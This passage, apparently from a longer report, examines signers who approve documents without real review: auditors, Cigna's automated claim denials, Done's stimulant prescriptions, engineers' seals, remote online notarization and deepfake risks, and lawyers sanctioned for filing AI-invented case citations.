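In May 2024 BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC permanently barred both from auditing the companies it oversees, and credited its own staff's investigation with stopping them. Clients, including Donald Trump's social media company, had to find new auditors. According to the law firm Cooley, the new auditors had to re-audit every year covered by a client's next annual report. Honest clients therefore had to pay twice to have the same years audited.

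### Claim denials in 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna used software to prepare decisions for its doctors to approve. Its system, PxDx, checked whether Cigna considered the procedure on a claim justified for the patient's diagnosis. If so, Cigna could pay automatically. If not, a company doctor could deny the claim without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many states require an insurer's medical director to review patient files before denying a claim on medical grounds.

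Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims without reading them in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

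At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 74 doctors for those two months. The difference gives some idea of how much the insurer saved by skipping the review.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." The company said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that claims with the correct diagnosis codes could be approved automatically. A former official who helped design the program thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone," but said that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

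The doctors could not have read the files in 1.2 seconds, though the denials may still have been correct. If a claim has the wrong code, a doctor may have little to add. But sometimes a patient's history justifies an unusual test, and only someone who opened the file would know. Patients could appeal, and Cigna saved money when they didn't. In 2023 two members sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had failed to review their claims thoroughly and fairly, according to The Hospitalist. Some states later restricted automated denials.

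### Stimulants by subscription

Done, a California company founded by Ruthia He, offered online treatment for attention deficit disorder. It became a source of Adderall, a Schedule II stimulant, for more than 100,000 patients, according to *ADHD Startup's Founder Is Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Adderall Case* (Winkler, 2025). Its prescribers held real licenses and signed in their own names, so they would have passed the DEA's identity checks for electronic prescriptions.

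Prosecutors charged He in 2024, alleging that Done limited first appointments to less than 30 minutes, paid prescribers by the number of patients who received prescriptions, and paid nothing for follow-up care. They also alleged that patients could have a refill request generated automatically every month. Under those terms, a prescriber would have lost income by spending an hour reconsidering a patient's treatment instead of approving the refill.

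The prosecutors' case concerned whether the prescriptions had a legitimate medical purpose, so they did not need to show how long each signature took. The company unlawfully distributed more than 37 million pills, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Founder/CEO and Clinical President of Digital Health Company Sentenced to 72 Months* (2026). If each prescription was for 60 pills, that would be more than 600,000 signatures.

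Beginning in 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of Done's clinicians felt pressured to prescribe stimulants. In spring 2022 the pharmacy chains CVS and Walmart stopped filling the company's prescriptions for controlled drugs, a rare case of the pharmacist's second check working on a whole company at once. In November 2025 a jury convicted He and David Brody, Done's clinical president, of illegally distributing Adderall and conspiring to commit health care fraud (DEA, 2025). It also convicted He of conspiring to obstruct justice.

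In July 2026 a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million, according to *Telehealth ex-CEO sentenced in Adderall fraud case* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The prosecution thus punished the people who had set the pace of signing, which disciplining individual prescribers would not have done.

### Engineers' seals, lent and stolen

Licensing boards call it plan stamping when an engineer seals drawings she neither prepared nor supervised. Florida's board can fine her up to $5,000 for each offense, or suspend or revoke her license. Cases of plan stamping are much harder to count than foreclosure affidavits because a drawing doesn't record how many hours the engineer spent supervising it. Missouri's board brought charges against Jack Gillum only after the Hyatt walkways had fallen.

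Boards can more easily detect a stolen seal, because its owner will say that she never worked on the project. The Maryland Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* reports a significant increase in such misuse. The cases used to be rare and local, but recent complaints have involved Fiverr and Upwork, websites where customers hire freelancers from around the world. The board traced the misuse of three engineers' seals to someone in Bangladesh, and another person who posed as a Maryland engineer lived in Ukraine. Property owners, inspectors and building officials often uncover the fraud when they contact the engineer named on the drawings.

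The board recommends using digital signatures and routinely contacting every professional named on a project. Both would help. A thief who copies the image of a seal doesn't get the private key the engineer uses to sign digitally. The board also advises engineers to leave their license numbers out of emails and online profiles, but this offers less protection because a seal usually displays the number on every drawing the engineer has issued. None of these measures would catch an engineer who willingly seals a stranger's drawings, because her digital signature would verify and she would confirm the seal was hers if the building official called.

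### What the cases have in common

Apart from the stolen seals, most of these cases began with too much work for signers to do the promised review. The signers did not necessarily earn more by signing faster. Stephan testified that his pay didn't depend on volume, and DocX's forgers worked for an hourly wage. The employers had more to gain. DocX took in about $60 million between 2003 and 2009, and Cigna avoided the cost of reading hundreds of thousands of files. A ban on paying signers by the document would have changed the incentives at Done, but probably not at GMAC.

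The signers also rarely learned of their mistakes. Stephan worked in Pennsylvania and signed affidavits for courts across the country. If he got a balance wrong, the homeowner might discover it months later and might not have a lawyer to raise it. A Cigna doctor who wrongly denied a claim would hear about it only if the patient appealed and the case came back to the same doctor. Without feedback, someone who signs thousands of documents can come to believe the system works.

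Internal checks mostly failed because they examined the form of documents rather than their content, or because the people in charge could get around them. Bank of America's checkers looked at stamps. Brown lied to her parent company's auditors, and Borgers entered a user name in place of his firm's second reviewer. When Wells Fargo's signers complained that they were swearing to things they hadn't verified, their managers shortened the deadline.

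An affidavit that its signer never read looks the same as one the signer checked carefully, so the discoveries came largely from people who could get evidence beyond the signed documents. Cox could question Stephan under oath. Reporters obtained Cigna's internal records and interviewed former employees, and the SEC could demand an audit firm's files. Szymoniak had only public records, but DocX's forgeries were unusual in leaving visible evidence, because different people had signed Linda Green's name and their signatures did not match.

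That makes it impossible to work out from known cases how common the practice is:

Known cases = actual cases × chance of discovery

Twenty known cases could mean 40 actual ones if half come to light, or 2,000 if only one in a hundred does. The known cases are also likely to be unrepresentative. A signer who approves 10,000 documents a month can be caught by the volume alone, because no one could review that many properly, but the volume wouldn't expose someone who skims ten a day. It is also possible that most signers are careful, since careful signing doesn't prompt investigations.

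Even HUD's inspections don't solve this problem. All 21 Wells Fargo loans in one sample had affidavits signed without review, but the inspectors had come because of public allegations, and the sample was not designed to represent all of the bank's loans. The PCAOB's inspections are a better guide to ordinary practice, because the board inspects audit firms whether or not anyone has complained. It frequently criticizes the firms' quality reviews, which suggests that poor second reviews are common, although many of those failings were far less serious than Borgers's. Researchers can avoid the problem of discovery altogether by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewer catches, as some have since done with drafts written by AI.

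## Remote online notarization, from 2011

In 2011, Virginia became the first state to pass a law that let notaries notarize documents for someone over a video call. The law took effect on July 1, 2012. The notary had to be in Virginia, but the signer could be anywhere. A signer whom the notary didn't know generally needed to have already passed an identity check in person, or to hold a digital certificate that only the signer could unlock, for example with a fingerprint.

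Remote online notarization, or RON, spread slowly at first. Montana allowed a limited form in 2015, and Texas and Nevada followed in 2017. In 2018 the Uniform Law Commission added video to its model statute for notaries. Under the new section, a person on live video counts as personally appearing before the notary if the notary knows them, a credible witness vouches for them on oath, or they pass at least two types of identity proofing. The notary must also be reasonably sure of looking at the same document the signer signed. The notary records the session, keeps the recording for ten years, and states on the certificate that the signer appeared by video. A 2021 revision set out a procedure for paper documents. The signer signs in ink on camera, then sends the pages to the notary with a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that they are the ones signed on camera.

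Many older laws require a signer to appear before a notary. Under the Utah Legislature's *Remote notarization procedures* (2026), a lawful remote notarization satisfies any state law that requires someone to be in a notary's presence, so legislators didn't have to amend those laws one by one.

### From emergency orders to permanent laws

When the pandemic closed offices in March 2020, fewer than half the states had a RON law. Governors in most of the others issued emergency orders. New York's order let a signer show a photo ID on an ordinary video call, sign on paper and send the notary a copy the same day. It didn't require a software check of the ID or questions about the signer's past. New York replaced the order with a stricter permanent system in 2023.

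Published counts of the states that allow remote notarization differ. *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?* (Motto, 2026), a page from Proof, the largest seller of the service, first gives the number as 49 states and the District of Columbia, with California the only exception. It later lists 42 states with laws in effect, three with laws not yet in effect, and five with none. The Mortgage Bankers Association counts 45 states and the District, according to *Remote closings are increasing, but fraud risks are following close behind* (Sexton, 2026). The National Notary Association counted 47 and the District in 2024.

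The three lower figures are compatible. Motto's 42 states plus three more make 45. The remaining five are Alabama, Connecticut, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina. A looser count would include Connecticut and Alabama, making 47. Connecticut has allowed some remote notarization since 2023, but not for real estate closings. Alabama lets a signer appear by video, but the notary must sign in ink, so the process isn't fully online.

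No reasonable count reaches 49. Georgia's bill failed in the state senate in April 2026 on a 26 to 26 vote, according to GBA's *Happenings at the State Capitol* (2026), a newsletter from the state's bankers' association. The legislature then adjourned, which ended every bill that had not passed, as the Judicial Council of Georgia's *Weekly Legislative Report* (2026) confirms. The South Carolina Legislature's *South Carolina Electronic Notary Public Act* (2021) lets notaries register to work with electronic documents, but Motto lists the state as having no RON law. The most useful figure for 2026 is therefore about 42, the number of states whose own notaries could work online.

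People in the other states can still use the service. States generally recognize a notarial act that was lawful where the notary is commissioned, so a Virginia notary can act for someone in Mississippi. Motto describes this as settled law and says that documents notarized online are valid in all 50 states. But on the same page, Motto warns that Connecticut bars online notarization for its real estate closings, even when the notary is elsewhere, and that some lenders and other recipients have their own policies.

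California passed its law in 2023 but gave its secretary of state until January 1, 2030 to build the technology. Until then, Californians can use notaries in other states. California's law will be stricter than most, because a notary won't be able to identify a remote signer by personal knowledge or through a witness. Another bill, AB 1977, would require online platforms to register with the state every year and stop notaries from charging for a session that they cut short. It had passed the Assembly and was awaiting a vote in the Senate in mid-June 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *July 1 2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026). The fee rule would protect customers whose connection fails, but it would also give notaries a small financial incentive to continue when they have doubts about a signer.

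A federal law could settle the differences between states. The SECURE Notarization Act would let notaries in every state work online, set minimum standards, and require courts and other states to accept the resulting notarizations. The House passed earlier versions in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate did not. Members introduced the current version in the House on March 3, 2025, as the *Securing and Enabling Commerce Using Remote and Electronic Notarization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, H.R. 1777), and a Senate bill followed in May. Trade groups for title insurers and mortgage lenders support the legislation, according to a statement from one of its sponsors (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Both bills were still in committee on July 1, 2026, and will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The industry is still campaigning for mandatory recognition, which suggests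 that acceptance across state lines is less certain than Motto's page implies.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a woman in Ohio is selling a vacant lot in Florida and must acknowledge the deed, which means declaring before a notary that she signed it willingly. The buyer's title company, which checks who owns the land and insures the buyer against mistakes, sends her a link to an online platform. The details vary by platform and by the notary's state, but the session would usually go as follows.

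| Step | What software does | What the notary does |
|---|---|---|
| ID document | Examines photographs of the front and back of her license and compares the details with outside records | Sees the result and an image of the license |
| Knowledge questions | Writes questions from her credit and address history, times her and scores the answers | Nothing |
| Face match, on some platforms | Compares a selfie with the photo on the license and tests whether the selfie shows a live person | Sees the result |
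| Live video | Connects and records the call | Compares her face with the license and talks to her |
| Willingness and understanding | Nothing on most platforms | Decides whether she seems confused, pressured or coached |
| Signing | Adds her electronic signature to the deed | Watches her sign, or hears her confirm a signature she made earlier |
| Certificate and seal | Fills in the certificate and seals the file with the notary's private key | Decides whether to complete the act, and authorizes the signature and seal |
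| Record | Stores the video and a journal entry for the period the state requires | Remains responsible for keeping them |

When the signer is a stranger, software already does most of the identification. The notary makes the final decision, but relies on results they usually can't check. They must still judge for themselves whether the signer is willing, from only a short conversation. For transactions connected with Alabama, the average meeting lasts eight minutes, according to Proof's *Alabama remote online notarization laws and recognition*. The foreclosure robo-signers' notaries spent only seconds on each document. A recording would also show if the notary had never met the signer.

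The knowledge questions ask, for example, which of five figures was the signer's mortgage balance last month. Most states require four correct answers out of five within two minutes, according to the National Notary Association. If someone has the same chance, p, of answering each question correctly, and the questions are independent, then:

Chance of passing = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A stranger who guesses among five choices has p = 0.2 and passes about 0.7% of the time. A relative, or a thief who has bought the victim's credit report, might know four answers in five (p = 0.8) and would then pass 74% of the time. An honest signer who remembers nine answers in ten would fail 8% of the time. The questions therefore stop guessers much more reliably than informed impostors. The association warns that many frauds with notarized documents involve close family members, who could sit off camera and supply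 the answers.

States differ on how much of this they require. Utah's statute requires only live video and an image of an identity document good enough for the notary to rely on, though its regulators can add technical rules. The Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* (2026), in force since October 1, requires two government IDs and a check of public or private records, unless the notary knows the signer. It also requires the notary to judge, before notarizing, whether the signer seems incompetent, confused about what the transaction will do, or under pressure, which the model statute does not. The act's title refers to a ban on remote notarization of some deeds, but its text doesn't contain one.

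### The dispute over two forms of identity proofing

Many states adopted the model statute's rule that a remote signer must pass two different types of identity proofing. Hardy (2025), in *Updating the Identity Proofing Paradigm for Remote Online Notarization*, argues that this rule sets the number of checks without considering what each one achieves. Hardy is a lawyer for Proof, which sells remote online notarization and would benefit from the changes he proposes.

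He distinguishes validation from verification. Validation establishes that an identity exists, usually by examining a government ID and comparing it with official or other reliable records. Verification establishes that the identity belongs to the person on the screen. Knowledge questions and face matching are both forms of verification, so a platform could use those two checks, satisfy the law, and never find out whether the driver's license was real. An impostor with a forged license that showed their own face would pass the face match. Two separate examinations of ID documents would only validate the identity, so a thief holding someone else's genuine documents could pass both.

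Hardy is right about this. The usual combination of an ID examination and knowledge questions covers both tasks, but the rule doesn't ensure that platforms choose it. He also notes that NIST, the federal standards agency, doesn't accept knowledge questions for high-assurance identity checks, and he prefers face matching.

His second proposal is weaker. He wants states to let a platform validate someone once, save the result, and ask for only a face scan on later visits, because "a validated identity stays validated." That would be convenient for a landlord who signs deeds every month. But if an impostor passed the first check, the platform would compare the impostor's face with the impostor's own saved photo in every later session. The license might also have expired since the first check, or its owner might have reported it stolen. The plan would also make later sessions depend on a face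 scan even though faces on video are getting easier to fake.

New York had a similar argument over how precise the rules should be. Its regulators first proposed that platforms meet a NIST standard called Identity Assurance Level 2, which vendors commonly meet with an ID scan and a selfie, then allowed any industry-accepted standard at least as secure. Michael Magrath, an adviser on digital identity, objected that the state had not said who would decide whether another standard was good enough, according to Biometric Update's *New York State called out for fuzziness added to ID proofing regs* (2023). A flexible rule lets platforms adopt better methods without waiting for the legislature, but the county that records a deed and the family that buys the house can't easily tell which standard a platform used.

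### Fraud on paper and on video

Deed fraud can be committed without a video call. In May 2024, a company calling itself Naussany Investments tried to auction Graceland, Elvis Presley's former home in Memphis. It claimed that his daughter, Lisa Marie Presley, had pledged the house for a $3.8 million loan before she died. The papers carried the name and stamp of a Florida notary, who swore that she had never met Presley or notarized anything for her. A judge stopped the sale. Lisa Findley, a Missouri woman, pleaded guilty to mail fraud over the scheme, and a federal court sentenced her in September 2025 to four years and nine months in prison.

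*Preventing Notary Fraud* (Silberstein, 2024), another paper from Proof, points out that a forger can copy a notary's name and seal from deeds in the public records. Online notarization makes it harder to forge a deed this way, or to alter one unnoticed, because the notary adds a digital signature. The recording also provides evidence that paper rarely does. If someone had claimed that Presley signed online, her family could have demanded the video.

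These protections have gaps. Silberstein writes that many states and certificate issuers require only basic protection for a notary's private key, such as a password, and recommends a second factor and a separate security device. No state had a public register in which a buyer could look up a notary's digital certificate, although Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia made notaries register theirs with the state. Some counties also record a printout of the electronic deed. The printout loses the digital signature and is as easy to forge as any other paper document.

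More importantly, a criminal can choose the method. As long as counties accept paper documents, someone who fears the knowledge questions can forge a stamp or find a careless notary instead, and better online security won't protect the homeowner.

Fraud against an honest notary is harder to measure. An American Land Title Association survey found that 28% of US title companies saw at least one attempt in 2023 to sell a property by impersonating its owner, and 19% saw one in April 2024 alone. This may reflect a real rise, though people also remember last month better than last year. The survey didn't measure what share of sales were fraudulent or separate online sessions from in-person meetings.

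Elise Kessler, a New York real estate lawyer, asked the claims departments of several title companies about remote closings and told Sexton that "they are absolutely seeing an increase" in fraud, but she gave no figures. Some of her examples concern a different practice, in which a lender pays a notary about $50 to visit a borrower's home and collect signatures. That notary meets the signer in person but may barely glance at their ID and has no link to the title company. Her warning about notarizing a signature over Zoom describes New York's emergency arrangement better than a session with all the checks in the table.

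No one appears to have published fraud rates for online or paper notarization, so the data can't show which is safer. Comparing known cases could also mislead, because a recording makes online fraud easier to prove. When the notary has never met the signer, an online session with a proper ID examination is probably better at catching a fake license than a notary who looks at the card for a few seconds. The software checks contribute much more to that advantage than the video, which is the part of the session AI threatens most.

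### Deepfakes

A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person. In mid-2024 the National Notary Association knew of no attempt to use one in an actual remote notarization. It still took the danger seriously because criminals had recently used a faked video meeting to trick a company employee into paying $25 million. An impostor in a notarization would need a likeness that could hold a conversation in real time, a cloned voice, a way to get both into the session, and enough stolen information to pass the identity checks.

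A few months later, a Florida title company asked the supposed owner of a vacant lot to join a video call before a sale. The woman who appeared was computer-generated, apparently from footage of a missing person, and the company stopped the sale. The call was the company's own precaution, not a notarial session, but the same fake could have appeared before a notary. Public accounts of a deepfake passing a complete online notarization are scarce. A successful one might go unnoticed until the real owner tried to sell or received no tax bill, and an insurer could then settle the claim quietly.

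The association identified a notary's acquaintances as one of the weakest points. A notary who recognizes the signer may skip the ID examination and the questions, so a convincing fake of a friend can get past every check. According to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries, Virginia removed personal knowledge as a way to identify signers, effective July 1, 2026. Alabama kept it for remote sessions in a law passed the same spring. Virginia's approach is safer for video, even though knowing the signer was once the best evidence a notary could have for paper documents.

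Alabama's act instead relies on notaries to spot fakes. They must refuse to continue if the signer's image "appears to be artificially generated." The National Notary Association suggests watching for odd lip movements, skin that doesn't match the signer's age, and unnatural reflections in their glasses, or asking the signer to wave or clap. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 studies and found that people identified deepfakes correctly only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deepfakes have improved since then, and advice on spotting them dates quickly. The rule may still be useful because it gives a notary who suspects a fake clear legal grounds to stop, but few notaries will be able to detect deepfakes reliably.

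Platforms are adding automatic fraud detection. In August 2026, Secured Signing began repeatedly matching the signer's face during the call and checking for deepfakes (Jadhav, 2026, *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization*). The aim is to stop a fraudster from taking the place of someone who has already passed the identity checks. A Michigan bill introduced in February would require notaries to confirm the signer's identity again during the video call.

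Detectors also raise false alarms, and because fakes are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves a deepfake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of honest signers. In 10,000 sessions, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. A notary who has cleared dozens of honest signers after an alarm may come to dismiss the next one. When the detector raises no alarm, the notary may trust it too much, a form of automation bias. A platform can reduce both risks by following an alarm with a second, different check instead of leaving the notary to decide by eye.

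The National Notary Association says the surest remedy is to meet in person, which every state still allows. Legislators have been tightening the rules for those meetings too, adding some of the records and checks they first required online. Arizona will require some signers to leave a thumbprint in the notary's journal, Utah made journals mandatory, and Virginia now requires notaries to keep records of paper acts for at least five years, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries. A Rhode Island law lets a notary refuse someone who won't provide enough information for identity proofing or won't pay for it.

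### Online notarization in Germany

Germany allows notarization by video only for certain company matters. An EU directive required member states to make online company formation possible, and since August 1, 2022, founders in Germany have been able to set up a GmbH, the usual form of private limited company, by video conference with a notary. A year later, Germany extended the procedure to some other company decisions. Land sales and transfers of GmbH shares still require a meeting in person.

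Germany's federal chamber of notaries runs the video system, so no private platform competes to make the checks quicker. Each founder uses the electronic identity function of an ID card, with a PIN, and the system reads an official photo from the chip in the card or a passport. The notary compares that photo with the face on the screen. American platforms usually examine a photograph of a plastic card, which a criminal can alter far more easily than government-signed data on a chip. An impostor with the card and PIN could still get through the German checks using a deepfake of the cardholder, but stealing both is much harder than finding someone's old addresses.

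The notary then reads the deed aloud, explains what it commits the founders to, and answers their questions. Everyone signs with a qualified electronic signature. A notary who doubts someone's identity or legal capacity can stop the session and insist on meeting in person. An impostor would have to keep up a longer conversation than with an American notary, and software that replaced the notary would have to give legal advice as well as check faces.

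Louisiana, whose law has French and Spanish roots, faces a similar choice. Its remote notarization law doesn't cover authentic acts, the formal documents that parties sign before a notary and two witnesses. In May 2026, both chambers of the legislature asked the state's law institute to study whether it should.

### Whether software may act as the notary

Software already checks the ID, presents the questions and applies the seal, but current rules don't allow it to conduct the conversation. Both the model statute and the standards from NASS, the association of secretaries of state, allow only an individual to be a notary, so neither a company nor its software can notarize a deed.

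Other provisions lead to the same result. A notary who works remotely must be physically in the state that commissioned them, and Alabama requires them to attest to this on the recording. Under the NASS standards, a notary's passwords, security devices and biometric data must stay under that notary's control alone, so the notary may not lend them to an AI agent. The standards also forbid a notary from identifying someone who doesn't appear merely because an electronic process has authenticated their signature.

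None of these provisions mentions AI as a notary, though Alabama does tell notaries what to do about an artificial signer. A customer who met a convincing synthetic notary on a platform couldn't easily tell, and would end up with a certificate that no commissioned human had made. Looking up the notary's name in the state's register wouldn't help if the platform had used a real notary's name and key.

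A notary could also let software conduct the interview and then click to approve the result. She would probably satisfy the rules if she watched the whole session and spoke to the signer herself. But if she ran ten sessions at once and looked in only when an alarm sounded, the signers would not really have appeared before her, even though the video, seal and journal entry would all look complete. An investigator could discover the overlap by comparing the times of the recordings.

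Since May 6, 2026, Utah counties may accept digitally authenticated records as an alternative to notarized ones, under standards and an approval process set out in HB 319. A county that accepts such a record relies on the technology rather than a notary to establish where it came from, which avoids the question of whether a machine can hold a notary's commission.

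## Professionals signing work drafted by AI, from 2023

On March 1, 2023, the New York lawyer Peter LoDuca signed and filed a court paper that cited court decisions that did not exist. His client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight, and the airline wanted the case dismissed, saying he had sued too late. LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the paper, but LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court.

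According to Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz had used ChatGPT, which invented the cases cited in the filing. A second lawyer, LoDuca, was involved because of the court's rules on who could appear. He read the filing for flow and grammar, but he looked up none of the decisions and did not ask Schwartz about his research, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

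Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the judge ordered copies, LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, attaching excerpts of the invented decisions. In one, a claim over a man's death turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for that decision without finding it, but he testified that he "just never thought it could be made up." LoDuca also got extra time by falsely telling the judge that he was on vacation.

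Castel wrote that lawyers may properly use a reliable AI tool, but that Rule 11, which requires a reasonable inquiry before signing, already made them responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and fined them and their firm $5,000. They also had to notify each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, according to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023). Castel suggested that a prompt confession would have changed the outcome.

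### The growth of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal data company Vaquill. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a slightly later total of 2,203, apparently from the same database, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of those matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support, which is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

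Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Another 885 American entries involved people who represented themselves.

The database covers only decisions that discuss false citations, so its numbers don't measure how often lawyers file them. Some of those decisions ended in a warning. Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them. Demir's figures imply 939 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so the count for 2026 will probably rise too.

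Better models have not removed the need to check their citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.2% from the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 and 6.6% from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name and reference didn't match, so the full error rates were higher. OpenAI has since released newer models.

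Even a low error rate matters when a brief cites many cases:

Chance of at least one false citation = 1 − (1 − error rate)ⁿ

With 30 citations and independent errors, the chance is about 31% at GPT-4o's rate and 87% at GPT-5.1's. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer.

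### Harsher sanctions

Two years after *Mata*, in which a lawyer trusted a longtime colleague, an Alabama lawyer named William Cranford trusted his supervisor, Matthew Reeves. Cranford drafted two motions for the state's former prison commissioner, and Reeves added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Five were false. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He told the judge that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added.

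In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded Cranford, Reeves and the head of their practice group, removed them from the case, and referred them to the state bar. She wrote that the usual reprimands and modest fines had proved "insufficient deterrents." Those penalties had little effect when a client kept its lawyer after learning what he had done, as the Alabama agency did.

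Other courts have imposed penalties heavier than small fines. The table draws on Vaquill's review of court orders, the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Weekly Inference*, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Noticed the fakes before a hearing, kept quiet, then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
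| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204, the largest US amount in the database for a case involving a lawyer |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Asked to correct a filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, June 2026 | Cited invented authorities on both sides of the same dispute | All four lawyers removed; two barred from the district for two years |
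| Discipline of Arleesha Wilson, Ohio, November 2026 | Cited four fake cases, and neglected clients in other matters | Indefinite suspension |

When ordered to produce the four cases, Wilson had filed 1,395 pages of other decisions instead. A federal judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The state could still take away her license.

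Most penalties remain small. The median is $3,000 among American cases involving a lawyer for which the database records an amount, and only 116 of the 587 entries list a professional sanction. Oregon's Court of Appeals set penalties of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for a fabricated quotation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the country's highest such award.

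Courts differ on how to treat a lawyer who signs late in the process. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors. Such leniency could weaken the signature as a safeguard, because a lawyer who receives a brief too late to check it can refuse to sign.

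### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

The number of cases has risen as penalties have become harsher, but that doesn't prove the penalties had no effect:

Recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with a false citation × share that courts catch and discuss

If lawyers drafted three times as many filings with AI, and fear of sanctions halved the share with a false citation, recorded cases would still rise by half. Nobody has counted AI-drafted filings well enough to separate the effect of sanctions from that of wider AI use. The evidence does show that the total has grown despite sanctions.

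The effect may be limited. About 59% of the American entries involve people without a lawyer, who have no license to lose. Deterrence also works poorly on people who don't know they are taking a risk, and Schwartz apparently didn't know. Ignorance has become a less believable excuse since 2023. Reeves knew his firm restricted the use of AI and ignored the policy. Lawyers have also told courts that they lacked time to check, much as the foreclosure signers did, although looking up one case usually takes a few minutes.

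False citations are unusually easy to expose because opposing lawyers have every reason to look for them, and judges now expect them to do so. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations to cases that did not exist, though it did not penalize the lawyer who failed to check, the ABA Journal reported. Invented facts may be harder to find. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

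Some proposed rules would make lawyers' duty to check their citations more explicit. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal would make signing a filing a statement that its citations are not fabricated, according to Demir. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a similar certification but decided against it. Rule 11 already requires this inquiry, so an explicit promise would mainly remind lawyers of it.

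Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal excerpts and had models look for them. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to a legal database, found 84.4% of the false citations but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its overall score, which also counts false alarms, implies that about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would have to look up many good citations to find the bad ones, but that is still less work than looking up every citation. Even this reduced checking would be difficult for people who can't afford a commercial legal database.

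### What engineering boards require

Engineers can't check a new building's beams against a database, the way lawyers can check whether a cited case exists, so engineering boards have had to decide how a licensee should check an AI's design. Raybon asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produced. Florida has kept its rule that a licensed engineer must have responsible charge of the work.

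The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' early *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool and concludes that existing rules are adequate. North Carolina's licensing board goes further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (July 2025) require a licensee to be able to reproduce the AI's output "independently from any AI program."

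NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 the same year. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026 in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not made it law. In Canada, PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, accepts in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers often can't inspect how a language model works, and asks for more testing and review instead.

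| Body | What an engineer who uses AI should do | Force |
|---|---|---|
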